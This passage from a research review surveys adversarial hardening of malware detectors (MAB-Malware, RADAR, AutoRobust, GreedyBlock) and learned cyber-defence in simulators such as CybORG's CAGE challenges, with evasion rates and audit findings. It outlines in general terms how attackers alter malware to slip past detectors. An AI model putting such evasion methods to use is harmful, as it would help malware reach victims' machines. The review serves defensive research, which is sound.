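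Once a file gets through, the program prunes the changes it made. It removes them one at a time, resubmits the file each time, and discards any change the file can pass without. It then tries to replace each remaining change with a smaller one. The program credits only the changes that survive, and adds any useful content to the row as a new machine. Pruning deals with the credit problem that hampered gym-malware and shows the defender which features the detector was relying on.

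Song and colleagues tried this on 5,000 malicious files. MAB-Malware got 74.4% of them past a decision-tree detector built on EMBER, the predecessor of Joyce and colleagues' dataset, and 97.72% past MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. A genetic algorithm, which creates new variants from the most successful earlier ones, got 50.0% and 63.6% past the same two detectors. Gym-malware did worst, and training its agent made almost no difference.

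These tools allowed different moves, so Song and colleagues also compared learning methods using a single set of moves. The bandit still did much better than random choice. Its advantage was smaller against three commercial antivirus products, where it raised the evasion rate by 8 to 9 percentage points on two and hardly at all on the third.

An evasion in these experiments means a file got past a scan. When Song and colleagues ran 30 altered ransomware files that had passed the scans, two of the three products detected their behaviour and blocked them. The third let all 30 encrypt the machine's files, although its online version caught them.

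MAB-Malware is still in use. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) includes it among five programs for generating evasive files and leaves out gym-malware because it overlaps heavily with MAB-Malware.

Later work, however, suggests that sequences matter. In *RADAR*, Ebrahimi, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a sequential attacker on Windows malware and concluded from its most successful attacks that the order of changes matters. On Android, McFadden and colleagues adapted the designs of five earlier learning attackers, including MAB-Malware, and gave them all the same moves. Their own sequential attacker beat all five by 5.6 to 22.2 percentage points.

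McFadden and colleagues also measured how much learning contributed. Their attacker evaded detection 78.8% of the time on average, compared with 59.4% for a version that chose changes at random. When the practice detector was of the same type as the target, the rates were 96.6% and 62.6%. Learning therefore added far more than the one to three percentage points it added in gym-malware. But random changes still got more than half of the malware through, so a high evasion rate may be due more to the range of changes the attacker is allowed to make than to what it has learned.

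Some of the improvement came from better rewards. An untrained attacker gets caught nearly every time, so if each failed submission loses it a point, it can learn never to submit anything. McFadden and colleagues prevented this by forcing a submission every ten steps during training, without a penalty. For hardening, where the defender can see the detector's scores, they rewarded each change according to how far it lowered the malware score, so the attacker gets feedback before any file evades detection.

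### One round of retraining or several

Jurečková and colleagues used MAB-Malware to find out whether one trip round the loop is enough. Their detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and it read the features defined by EMBER. They ran a separate experiment for each of three malware families, Mokes, Strab and DCRat, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless files per family. They set some of these aside for testing and compared three defenders:

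- One trained only on the original files.
- One also trained on the evasive files from a single attack.
- One went through repeated rounds. In each round MAB-Malware attacked the latest detector, starting again from the original malware, and the defender retrained on the evasive files from every round so far.

Finally, MAB-Malware attacked each finished detector using the test files. The table gives the evasion rate, with the average number of queries (submissions to the detector) per success in brackets:

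| Family | No hardening | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% (15.93) | 6.25% (932.33) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% (31.17) | 45.28% (79.71) | 1.89% (3,118) |
| DCRat | 96.00% (16.44) | 90.00% (60.13) | 0% |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but almost useless for DCRat. (The paper's text describes the DCRat result as a slight increase, but its table shows a decrease.) The retrained DCRat detector had learned to catch the attacks it was shown, but MAB-Malware found others. Training against only the latest attacks has this weakness, and keeping all the old attacks in the training data seems to have overcome it here.

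The number of new evasive files in each round shows how the games went:

| Family | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 130 | 139 | 5 | 4 | – |
| DCRat | 155 | 155 | 155 | – | – |
| Strab | 128 | 118 | 25 | 99 | 1 |

None of the three shows steady progress. With DCRat, the attacker produced a full batch of evasive files three times in a row and then none. With Strab, evasions fell to 25 in the third round and rose to 99 in the fourth. A defender who stopped after round three would have thought the work was nearly done, but the latest retraining had either opened a new gap or left an old one for the attacker to find.

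After hardening, accuracy on unaltered files also rose from 90% to 98% for Strab and from 98% to 100% for DCRat, and stayed at 100% for Mokes.

The evasion rates are consistent with small test sets of 48 malicious files for Mokes, 53 for Strab and 50 for DCRat. If so, Strab's 1.89% is one file, and DCRat's fall from 96% to 90% is three files. The hundredfold rise in queries for Strab, from 31 to 3,118, depends on a single success. Even if none of 50 files evades detection, the true evasion rate could be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level.

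The test sets were also too small to measure false alarms precisely. They were roughly balanced, so each contained only about 50 harmless files. A detector that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of several percent, while many uses need less than 0.1%. Each detector also had to distinguish only one malware family from harmless software, which is much easier than what an antivirus product has to do.

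### Has the attacker run out of attacks?

Jurečková and colleagues conclude that all three games reached an approximate equilibrium. For Mokes and DCRat they report zero exploitability.

Their test does support part of this, because it shows that the detectors had not simply memorised the old evasions. MAB-Malware used files that were new to the detectors and, unlike Anderson and colleagues' agent, attacked the finished detectors directly and could adapt to them.

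Exploitability depends on the best attack the permitted moves allow, but the experiment measured the best attack MAB-Malware could find. MAB-Malware generated both the training attacks and the final test attacks, using the same moves. If some evasions require changes in a particular order, it may miss them in both training and testing because it treats changes as independent. Jurečková and colleagues describe the attacker as white-box, but MAB-Malware needs only the detector's verdicts. An attacker that used the detector's internals might do better.

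McFadden and colleagues have more direct evidence that an attacker can stop succeeding too early. They hardened Android detectors over 15 rounds and trained a new attacker from scratch in each. When every attacker got the same amount of training, the number of new evasive files collapsed after five rounds, so the game had converged by the usual test. When they doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, the attackers kept finding new evasive files through all 15.

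Jurečková and colleagues' games lasted three to five rounds. They used a different attacker and different files, so the attacker might have found nothing more with extra effort. Still, when an attacker stops finding evasions, the defender should give it a larger budget before concluding that none are left. *MDEA* (2020), which used an evolutionary attacker, has a similar weakness in its stopping rule. It repeated the loop until the detector's accuracy settled at an acceptable level, which could also happen because the attacker had reached its limit.

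Other attackers kept evading the detector after it was retrained. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) presents MalGAN, a neural network that learns to make malware look harmless to a detector. The researchers retrained the detector and then MalGAN, ten times. In each round, the retrained detector caught every existing evasive file, but the retrained MalGAN then produced new ones that the detector missed.

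*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) compares three attackers of this kind against a random forest. After five rounds of retraining, the forest caught 100% of the files from all three. Once the attackers had retrained too, it still caught 100% of the new files from one attacker, but only 16.96% of MalGAN's and 0.29% of Mal-D2GAN's. Testing against the first attacker alone would have missed this weakness.

These results don't contradict Jurečková and colleagues, because the games had different rules. MalGAN changes the detector's numerical input rather than editing an actual program, so it has options that a real malware author may lack. But the results do show that a finding that "the attacker can no longer get through" applies only to the particular attacker tested.

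A very low evasion rate may also mean that the retrained detector has learned to tell edited files from unedited ones, rather than malware from harmless software. Anderson and colleagues warned of this possibility after noticing that their editing software left recognisable traces in every file it changed.

Jurečková and colleagues' test can't rule out that the detector learned to recognise signs of editing rather than malware. They altered the malicious test files but not the harmless ones, so a detector that flagged every edited file would have scored perfectly. MAB-Malware also reuses content that has worked before, which gives the detector something else to recognise. The DCRat attacks may have collapsed suddenly after three full batches because the detector had found a mark that all the edited files shared, though it could equally have learned something useful about DCRat. Running harmless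 files through the same editing software and counting the false alarms would help to show which explanation is right.

### Earlier and larger experiments

Single rounds of retraining have worked much better on Android than they did for DCRat. In *Adversarial superiority in android malware detection*, Rathore, Nandanwar and colleagues (2023) built 36 detectors from 18 learning algorithms. Half classified apps by the permissions they request, and half by their intents, the messages that apps use to request actions from one another. The attacker could add up to six permissions or three intents to an app, and its reward was how much this raised the detector's estimated probability that the app was harmless.

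Two versions of the attacker, trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms, had average evasion rates of 95.75% and 96.87%, and needed only about two additions on average. Rathore and colleagues then retrained each detector once on the evasive apps and repeated the same attack. The evasion rates fell to 2.49% and 3.77%, and average accuracy on ordinary apps rose from 86% to 90%.

*RL-MAGE*, a companion study by Nandanwar, Rathore and colleagues, used the same collection of apps to test 30 detectors against an attacker that didn't know which learning algorithm it faced. Retraining the detectors once cut the strongest attacker's evasion rate from 93.27% to 1.05%, again with the same attack before and after.

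The difference from DCRat probably arose because these games were smaller. The attacker could choose from only 195 permissions and 273 intents and add just a few, so one batch of evasive apps may have covered most of what it could do. McFadden and colleagues' attacker had between 1,739 and 4,804 pieces of code to choose from, depending on which features the detector used, and it was still finding evasions in the fifteenth round.

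The data were also easier to classify than real traffic. About half of the apps were malicious, compared with the realistic 10% that McFadden and colleagues used. The malware came from a research collection published in 2014. Kan and colleagues' work on flawed test design is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures from such a mixture.

*An Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust Machine Learning-based Malware Detection* (Ebrahimi, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes what the researchers call a wargame for Windows malware, which alternates between strengthening the attacker and retraining the detector. They used 33.2 gigabytes of working malware and three public detectors. The decision-tree detector became 4 times more robust, MalConv 7 times, and NonNeg, a neural network designed to resist evasion, 11 times.

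The 2025 study *RADAR* develops this into a general framework. Its attacker chooses changes probabilistically, so it can produce many versions of the same file. Because a detector may catch some versions and miss others, *RADAR* keeps the attacker fixed until the detector has trained on enough of the attacker's output, then lets the attacker learn again. Retraining on only one evasive version of each file might teach the detector to recognize that version and little else.

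Before hardening, *RADAR*'s attacker evaded the decision trees 28.13% of the time, MalConv 22.99% and NonNeg 18.98%. The framework reduced attackers' success about sevenfold on average, which would leave roughly 3% to 4% of attacks succeeding. The starting rates are far below the 74.4% and 97.72% that Song and colleagues reported for detectors of the same kinds, but the two attackers had different moves and limits on their attempts. A multiple such as "seven times more robust" is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would do against a stronger attacker.

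McFadden and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, seven kinds of detector and ten repetitions of every test. They hardened some detectors against their own learning attacker and others against APG, an attacker that doesn't learn from experience. For each app, APG greedily adds whichever piece of code contributes most to lowering the malware score. They then tested each group of detectors against the attacker it hadn't trained with.

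Detectors trained against the learning attacker kept both attackers' evasion rates below 17%. Detectors trained against APG were more than five times as vulnerable to the learning attacker. McFadden and colleagues think the variety of evasive files explains much of the difference. They save these files throughout the attacker's training, including the crude early ones, so the detector sees many versions of each piece of malware. A greedy attacker, or one that has finished learning, tends to repeat the same few tricks.

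## Does the simulated attacker have to produce working malware?

The attacker in a training game doesn't have to build working malware, but its changes need to resemble changes real attackers can make. Some simulated attackers edit actual files, while others, such as MalGAN, edit only the numbers the detector reads. Editing the numbers can be thousands of times faster, but the altered numbers may not match any program that runs. Detectors hardened this way have stopped realistic attacks in some experiments and failed completely in others.

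### Numbers without a program

Researchers call the numbers a detector reads the feature space, and the programs themselves the problem space. Suppose a detector reads the total number of system functions a Windows program imports, plus a 1 or a 0 for each of several thousand specific functions, showing whether the program imports it. A piece of malware imports 40 of these functions, so its total is 40 and it has forty 1s. An attacker who edits only the numbers finds that a lower total makes the program look more harmless, and changes the 40 to 5 but leaves the forty 1s in place, a combination no file could produce. Changing thirty-five of the 1s to 0s would give numbers that a file could have, but the malware would lose functions it needs and would probably crash.

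It is easy to compute the list of numbers from a program but hard to turn an altered list back into a working program. McFadden and colleagues call this the inverse mapping problem.

In terms of the earlier min-max formula, the two kinds of attacker search different versions of $\Delta(x)$, the set of altered inputs. Let $g(z)$ be the numbers that the detector computes from program $z$, and let $T(z)$ be the program after a sequence of permitted moves:

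$$\Delta_{\text{feature}}=\{x' : \|x'-g(z)\|\le\varepsilon\}\qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{problem}}=\{g(T(z)) : T(z)\ \text{still works}\}$$

The first set contains every list of numbers within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, including impossible ones. The second contains only lists that come from working versions of the malware. Some of those may be much further away than $\varepsilon$, because a malware author doesn't care how different the file looks. A defender who trains on the first set can therefore miss feasible attacks while preparing for impossible ones.

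### The case for the shortcut

The first set is usually searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the detector's loss fastest and pulls the result back whenever it moves further than $\varepsilon$ from the original example. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter one malware example, while AIMED took 45.3 seconds, more than 22,000 times as long. AIMED edits the file itself and runs it in a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) to check that it still works. PGD is also easier to set up because standard software already includes it, whereas somebody has to design and test every change to a real program.

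ReversingLabs, a company that sells malware detection, trains its own models on files with altered features instead of building working malware samples. It argues that this is less work and makes a model robust to theoretical attacks. It can also generate several altered versions of every training file during training. The company alters features that it thinks shouldn't decide the verdict, namely details of the file's header and signs that otherwise appear only in harmless files. Adding those signs corresponds to inserting harmless content into a file, so an attacker could make at least some of these changes.

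ReversingLabs tested the hardened model on millions of files with up to ten random feature changes each. It reports that the share of verdicts that changed fell almost to zero, with no loss of performance on unaltered files. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the test used the same kind of changes as the training. A real attacker would search for the changes that work best instead of picking them at random.

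*Phantomware* (2026) makes a more theoretical argument. A detector might correctly flag every working version of some piece of malware, so no method of generating working evasive malware can guarantee even one success for every combination of malware and detector. This is a problem for a defender who wants a steady supply of training examples. But it is a weak objection to realistic hardening, because if no working version evades the detector, the defender has nothing to fix for that file.

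### Hardening part of a commercial antivirus

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues tested the shortcut on a neural network that is one component of a commercial antivirus product, and found that the shortcut had almost no effect. The network reads a sandbox report, which lists what a program did when it ran, such as the files it opened, the commands it executed and the system functions it looked up.

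In the threat model, the attacker knows the training data, the network and its weights, and the tool that explains the network's decisions. The attacker wants the malware to pass as harmless while keeping its original functions. They can alter the compiled program but can't rewrite its source code or tamper with the detector's training data.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues worked out what such an attacker could do to a report. The attacker may add entries, because a program can do extra things, and may replace most entries, because a program can use different names. It may not delete anything, and it may not replace system functions, because replacing those could break the malware. If the attacker renames a file in one part of the report, the software renames it everywhere else, so that the report still describes a possible program.

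They named their method AutoRobust. Its attacker learns by reinforcement learning:

- The state is a set of 32 numbers from one of the network's last layers, which summarise the current report.
- Each action combines three choices: whether to add or replace an entry, which of the report's 13 sections to change, and what kind of text to put there.
- The reward grows as the network becomes less confident that the program is malicious.
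- An attempt ends when the report passes as harmless or the attacker has made 1,000 changes (2,000 in a second version). An average report has only about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous.

During training, the attacker edited reports and never built new programs, although the paper's subtitle describes the hardening as "through the Problem Space". Editing the reports took 45 hours, whereas running a new program for 150 seconds after every change would have taken about seven years. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues confirmed on a handful of running programs that the changes were possible and left the malware working. They point out that defenders have an advantage because they only need the numbers that a working program would produce, while attackers need the program itself.

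McFadden and colleagues used the same idea on Android. They calculated beforehand how each piece of code their attacker could add would change the detector's numbers. This let them run the game on those numbers alone while allowing only changes that an attacker could make to a real app.

The data for AutoRobust came from 26,200 Windows programs, of which 8,600 were harmless and 17,600 belonged to three malware families. The researchers hardened one model that separates malicious from harmless programs and another that also names the malware family. They trained a new attacker from scratch in each of 15 rounds, and one more for the final test on reports that neither side had seen. For comparison, they hardened the same models with gradient-based changes. The table gives the final attacker's evasion rates:

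| Model and number of changes allowed | No hardening | Gradient-based hardening | AutoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless, 1,000 | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Malicious or harmless, 2,000 | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| Malware family, 1,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Malware family, 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The fall from about 100% to about 0% that the paper highlights therefore applies to the family model. The plain malware detector started somewhat lower. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99% for every model.

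AutoRobust had an advantage in this comparison, because it had trained against attackers that used the same moves and learning method as the final attacker. That doesn't explain why gradient-based hardening achieved so little. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think the gradient mostly led to reports that no program could produce, or to changes that no attacker would want to make.

### What the guarantee covers

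The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. Give the attacker a reward $R$ of 1 for evading the detector and 0 for failing, and let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy with the permitted moves. The detector then resists attack with probability

$$p = 1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R].$$

The average of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the evasion rate, so under the theorem, a detector resists the best attacker exactly as often as that attacker fails. But the experiment measured only the best attacker that the search found, as in Jurečková and colleagues' games, so the true value of $p$ could be lower than estimated.

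The guarantee also doesn't cover malware authors who rewrite their source code, or behaviour that the reports don't record. The sandbox had no internet connection, so some malware may not have shown all of its behaviour.

### When unrealistic examples were enough

For each of three tasks, Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened one model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked both with the method used to generate the realistic examples.

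For text, the unrealistic attacker swapped characters and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. A proofreading program corrected 87.4% of the successful misspelled texts, compared with 7.31% of the synonym texts. For botnet traffic (the network activity of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attacker was PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, changes the numbers too, but keeps them consistent with each other, so that real traffic could have produced them. For Windows malware, the realistic attacker was AIMED. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each model still labelled correctly:

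| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware (PGD against AIMED) | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

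Training on unrealistic examples worked fully for botnets, partly for text and not at all for malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 and training the text models for up to 20 rounds instead of five, but neither closed the gap. They advise engineers to try unrealistic examples on a small scale first and drop them if they don't help.

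Making the numbers consistent wasn't enough for malware either. Every example from another attacker, MoEvA2, obeyed known rules about Windows files. For example, the total number of imports can't be smaller than the number of individual imports listed. Yet the model trained on these examples caught 75.75% of AIMED's files, slightly fewer than the model with no hardening. MoEvA2 also took 36 seconds per example, so it lost most of the speed advantage over producing working malware.

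To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction in which each attacker moved the numbers and how far it moved them. They measured distance with a ratio they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two examples, $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ is the altered version, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker is aiming for. AIMED's average was 42.26, so it moved files about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless file. PGD and MoEvA2 moved them about 2% of that distance. They also moved them in a different direction from AIMED, with a similarity of 0.39, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

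For botnets, PGD and FENCE changed the traffic features in nearly the same direction (similarity of 0.88 to 0.97), and on the traffic examined most closely, both changed the same feature the most. Training a detector to rely less on that feature would protect it against both attacks.

The measurements fit the malware failure well, but they don't fully explain why the text result fell between the other two. The two text attackers were about as similar in direction (0.89 and 0.92) as the two botnet attackers. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the misspelled texts clustered in a few places while the synonym texts were spread more widely, so the model's training missed many of the realistic attacks.

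The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so PGD attacked a separate neural network instead. The resulting examples may have been poorly suited to the forest. The botnet test attacked only malicious traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. The researchers checked ordinary performance with a ranking score that doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so that score can't rule out a rise in false alarms.

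### Broken files as training data

Any sequence of bytes is a file that a raw-byte detector such as MalConv can read, but careless changes to a program's bytes will usually stop it from running. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, hardened MalConv against three attacks that keep the program working. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves code to new places, and the third adds content that the program never uses.

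Training on working files from the attack used in the test cut the evasion rate from 26% to 6% for the first attack, from 90% to 5% for the second and from 84% to 30% for the third. But with the first attack as originally designed, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The researchers made the software faster, ran over 140 copies in parallel and cut each attack short, which reduced a training run to between one and ten days.

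Shortening the attacks used in training weakened the detector surprisingly little. In testing, attackers could make up to 200 passes over each file. Training on the code-moving attack with only one pass per file still reduced that attack's evasion rate from 90% to 30%, and training with ten passes reduced it to 9%.

Training on randomly chosen changes worked much less well, even though the files still ran. Random code moves lowered the evasion rate only from 90% to 78%, while changes chosen to mislead the detector lowered it to 13%. ReversingLabs also trains on random changes, which gives some reason to doubt how well its model would do against an attacker that searches for changes that evade it, although ReversingLabs changes different features and uses a different kind of detector.

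Lucas, Pai and colleagues then tried the opposite combination, with changes that misled the detector but broke the program. This method, called Greedy, lowered the evasion rates of the three attacks by 16, 26 and 36 percentage points, so training on broken files did help the detector resist attacks. But the detector also caught only 86% of ordinary malware, instead of 96%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

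A follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), improved the broken files. It grouped the altered bytes in continuous blocks, as two of the real attacks do, and altered fewer of the training files. It also blanked out random parts of the network's input during training, so that the detector couldn't rely on a few bytes. The table compares the most robust detector from this method, GreedyBlock, with the most robust one trained on working files from all three attacks:

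| | Working files | GreedyBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate of the most successful attack | 33% | 17% |
| Ordinary malware caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 91% | 96% |
| Computing time for training | about 173 days | about 11 days |

This is the strongest result in favour of the shortcut, since the detector trained on broken files did better on all three measures. The margin may be somewhat inflated, because Lucas, Lin and colleagues trained 375 detectors with different settings and chose the best one using the same 100 malicious files they used for the comparison. Blanking out input may also account for part of the gain. Still, the result fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation, because the blocks made the broken files more like the output of real attacks.

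The researchers still needed working malware to find out which detector was best. Attacking all 375 detectors took several months. They later found that they could use quick measurements, such as how smoothly a detector's output changes with its input, to identify the promising ones and save 50% to 80% of that work.

### Recent tests in both directions

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found no such benefit for a detector that turns each Windows file into an image and adapts every month to new malware. They attacked it with PGD, which slightly alters every pixel, and with MalGuise, which edits the program without breaking it. PGD evaded the original detector every time, and MalGuise 13% of the time.

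Training on MalGuise's programs cut MalGuise's evasion rate to 5% but gave no protection against PGD, which still succeeded every time. Training on PGD's images greatly reduced PGD's success, but nearly all the detectors trained this way did no better than the original against MalGuise at false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, and some did worse. The failure against MalGuise matters more to an antivirus company, because a malware author has to submit a program, not an altered image.

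The shortcut didn't save much time here either. Each monthly update took 0.76 hours with MalGuise's programs and 0.71 to 1.08 hours with PGD, because Li and colleagues had to attack only a small set of recent files. When they also attacked the older training files, an update took 18.4 hours and the detector missed far more ordinary malware, while MalGuise's evasion rate fell only from 5% to 3%.

Some contests now score the two kinds of robustness separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware competition in which one track lets the attacker directly change up to 100 of the detector's input features, while the other tests detectors on altered apps. Entries must keep their false-positive rate at or below 1% in both tracks.

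Another approach is to choose more carefully the numbers that describe a file to the detector. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that general-purpose learning algorithms can't account for how programs are built, so the experts who choose these numbers should deal with evasion at that stage. Suppose every change an attacker is allowed to make can only raise the numbers, and higher numbers never lower the malware score. Then no sequence of those changes can make a detected file evade detection, and the defender can know this without generating any attacks. The paper proves that every robust detector can be described in this form. Suitable numbers are hard to find because attackers can alter almost any feature of an unexecuted file by padding the file with useless content.

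## What have attack games on simulated networks produced?

Games on simulated networks can train both attacker and defender, and they usually produce a better attacker or a better response policy, which is a rule for choosing the next defensive action. A game against a malware detector ends when the detector labels the file, but an intruder in a company's network makes many moves, and after each alert the defender has to decide whether to shut a machine down, reinstall it or leave it alone. The software that raises the alerts normally stays the same, so these games harden detection only indirectly, if at all.

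### How a network becomes a game

Each game in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulated network from 2021, begins just after a break-in, with the attacker in control of one of the network's connected nodes (machines and services). The designers plant weaknesses in the nodes, such as a password left in a shared file. Each weakness has a condition that determines where it works, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password or control of another node. The simulator only looks up the outcome and doesn't carry out a real attack.

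The attacker can't see the whole network (partial observation), so it has to explore outwards from the nodes it controls. On each turn it can exploit a weakness on a node it controls, attack another node from there, or connect to another node. Its reward for taking a node is that node's value, so it earns more for a database server than for a test machine.

In a small simulated network from Microsoft, the best possible attack takes about 20 actions. People playing for the first time needed about 50 on average, and a program choosing actions at random needed about 500 in the run Microsoft showed. On a similar test network, some learning algorithms gradually reached human level, while others still performed poorly after 50 games.

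A player can win on an unchanging network by memorising a sequence of moves. To check for this, Microsoft trained an agent on a 4-node network and ran it on a 10-node network, where it did very well. But the two networks shared a structure, so the test is weak evidence of how the agent would do in a company that organises its network differently.

Only the attacker learned in these experiments. The defender found infected nodes and reinstalled them with fixed probabilities, regardless of what the attacker had learned. Microsoft called its own simulation simplistic and said the lack of real network traffic was a significant limitation. Without traffic, an intrusion detector has no input, so this version of the game can't harden one.

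### Letting the defender learn too

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) added a defender that learns. It could reinstall a node, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. Its reward was the negative of the attacker's latest reward, so the game was zero-sum except for a 5,000-point penalty on the defender if less than 60% of the network stayed available. Without that penalty, the defender could have won by switching everything off. The defender saw exactly which nodes were infected, so detection was perfect from the start and only the response policy could improve.

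When Kunz and colleagues first trained the two sides together, the attacker never learned to get past the first part of the network because, early in training, the defender kept breaking the availability rule, which ended the game and sent the attacker back to the start. The attacker scored 6 points in a game of 2,000 steps both with and without a defender, so its low score was not evidence of a strong defense. An attacker that had trained and played on an undefended network scored 320.

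Kunz and colleagues then let games continue after the defender broke the rule. The attacker now scored 96 against the defender and 310 on an undefended network, although another table gives 118 for what appears to be the same undefended test. If 118 is right, the defender was still facing a weak attacker.

They also tested defenders against a separately trained attacker. The attacker scored 321 with no defender, 127 (±52) against a defender trained on random attacks, and 99 (±23) against the jointly trained defender. Joint training may have helped, but the uncertainty ranges of the last two scores overlap. In early follow-up tests, a defender trained against an attacker using one learning algorithm did well against that attacker but poorly against one using a different algorithm.

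### The CAGE challenges

Most research on learned network defence uses the simulator CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym). It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests described in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). Entrants submit a defender, and the organisers run it against their own scripted attackers. The first two challenges used a small company network, and the third used a network of drones. The fourth uses a larger company network with a team of defending agents.

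*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the winner of the first challenge. The organisers tested it against two active attackers and one that did nothing, for 1,000 games at each of three lengths. A perfect score was 0, and the penalty for losing the operational server was 10 points per step. The winner's average scores against the active attackers ranged from −2.66 to −8.09, so even its worst average was fewer points lost than the penalty for losing that server for one step.

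The team's method partly explains its strong result. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one policy against each of the two active attackers. It then trained a third policy to choose between these policies during the game, so the defender only had to identify which of two attackers it was facing, both of which it had seen in training. A team from Cardiff University won the second challenge with a similar design. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, notes that the training environment contained too few kinds of attack to prepare such defenders for a wider range.

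The simulator also had faults. *CybORG++* (2024) found that several of the defender's actions in the second challenge didn't work as intended, and that the simulator misidentified one kind of decoy as another. These bugs probably influenced the strategies that defenders learned, because a policy can earn a high score by adapting to a bug that no real network has.

### What a CAGE score measures

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the fourth challenge in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers usually use as baselines. Both are response policies trained with PPO, and their published scores are −193.68 and −129.53, respectively. Defenders lose points for work that simulated users lose, services those users can't reach, and damage that the attacker completes.

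The simulator also deducts a point each time a defender orders a Restore, which resets a machine, but the challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty. The penalty accounted for 40.3 of the 50.89 points that separated the two defenders in the audit, so H-MARL led mostly by ordering fewer Restores rather than by limiting the attacker's damage.

A Restore takes five steps. If an agent receives another order while it is busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message, but still deducts points if the order was a Restore. Both defenders include a check that prevents this. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its losses more than doubled, growing by 145.98 points per game, even though its agents carried out exactly the same actions as before and events on the network were unchanged.

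Chance also affects the scores, so a new method may beat a published score by ten points without being better. The policies choose among actions at random, and repeated runs of KEEP gave a 95% interval from −202.61 to −180.07, whereas only 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the leaderboard. Training adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues fixed some faults in the training program and trained KEEP from scratch three times, the average scores ranged from −316.72 to −189.97.

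### A different attacker on the same network

Rice and colleagues next changed the scripted attacker's behavior without giving it any new moves. The new version, Wrecker, spent less time exploring, took full control of machines sooner and returned more often to machines it already held. Against Wrecker, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points, and H-MARL's rose from 136 to 843.

McFadden and colleagues' attacker needed extra moves to defeat hardened malware detectors, but here changing the proportions of the same moves was enough. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply, because a policy trained against one script is at most a best response to that script.

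Much of the extra loss was preventable given knowledge of which machines were infected. Rice and colleagues gave each defender a simple helper that could see the network's true state and restored infected machines. The helper recovered about two-thirds of the loss that Wrecker had added for KEEP, and 59% for H-MARL. Some of the extra loss may still have been unavoidable, since a more destructive attacker will do more damage even against the best defence.

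*Trident* trained only the attacker, by having it play against finished defenders. The attacker did heavy damage to both of these defenders and to others, including one in a different simulator, CyberWheel.

Varying the network layout during training can matter too. KEEP's training program had used a single layout. In a one-off comparison, Rice and colleagues trained one copy on a single layout and another on fresh layouts. The single-layout copy was ahead at every check until the last, when it was 70.4 points behind.

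### From simulation to working machines

Simulators describe networks and actions differently, so even moving an agent from one simulator to another is difficult. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tried this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* with attackers trained in CyberWheel. They wrote software that translated each simulator's observations and actions into common stages of an attack, and trained a neural network to make the two simulators' observations look alike.

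Using both the translation software and the neural network, the attacker won 60.5% of its games in CyberWheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame, a similar simulator where an attacker making random moves won 0.2%. The attacker did about as well in NetSecGame with the translation software alone, winning 47.4%. In CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel, it won none of 20 games with the translation software alone and all 20 with the neural network added.

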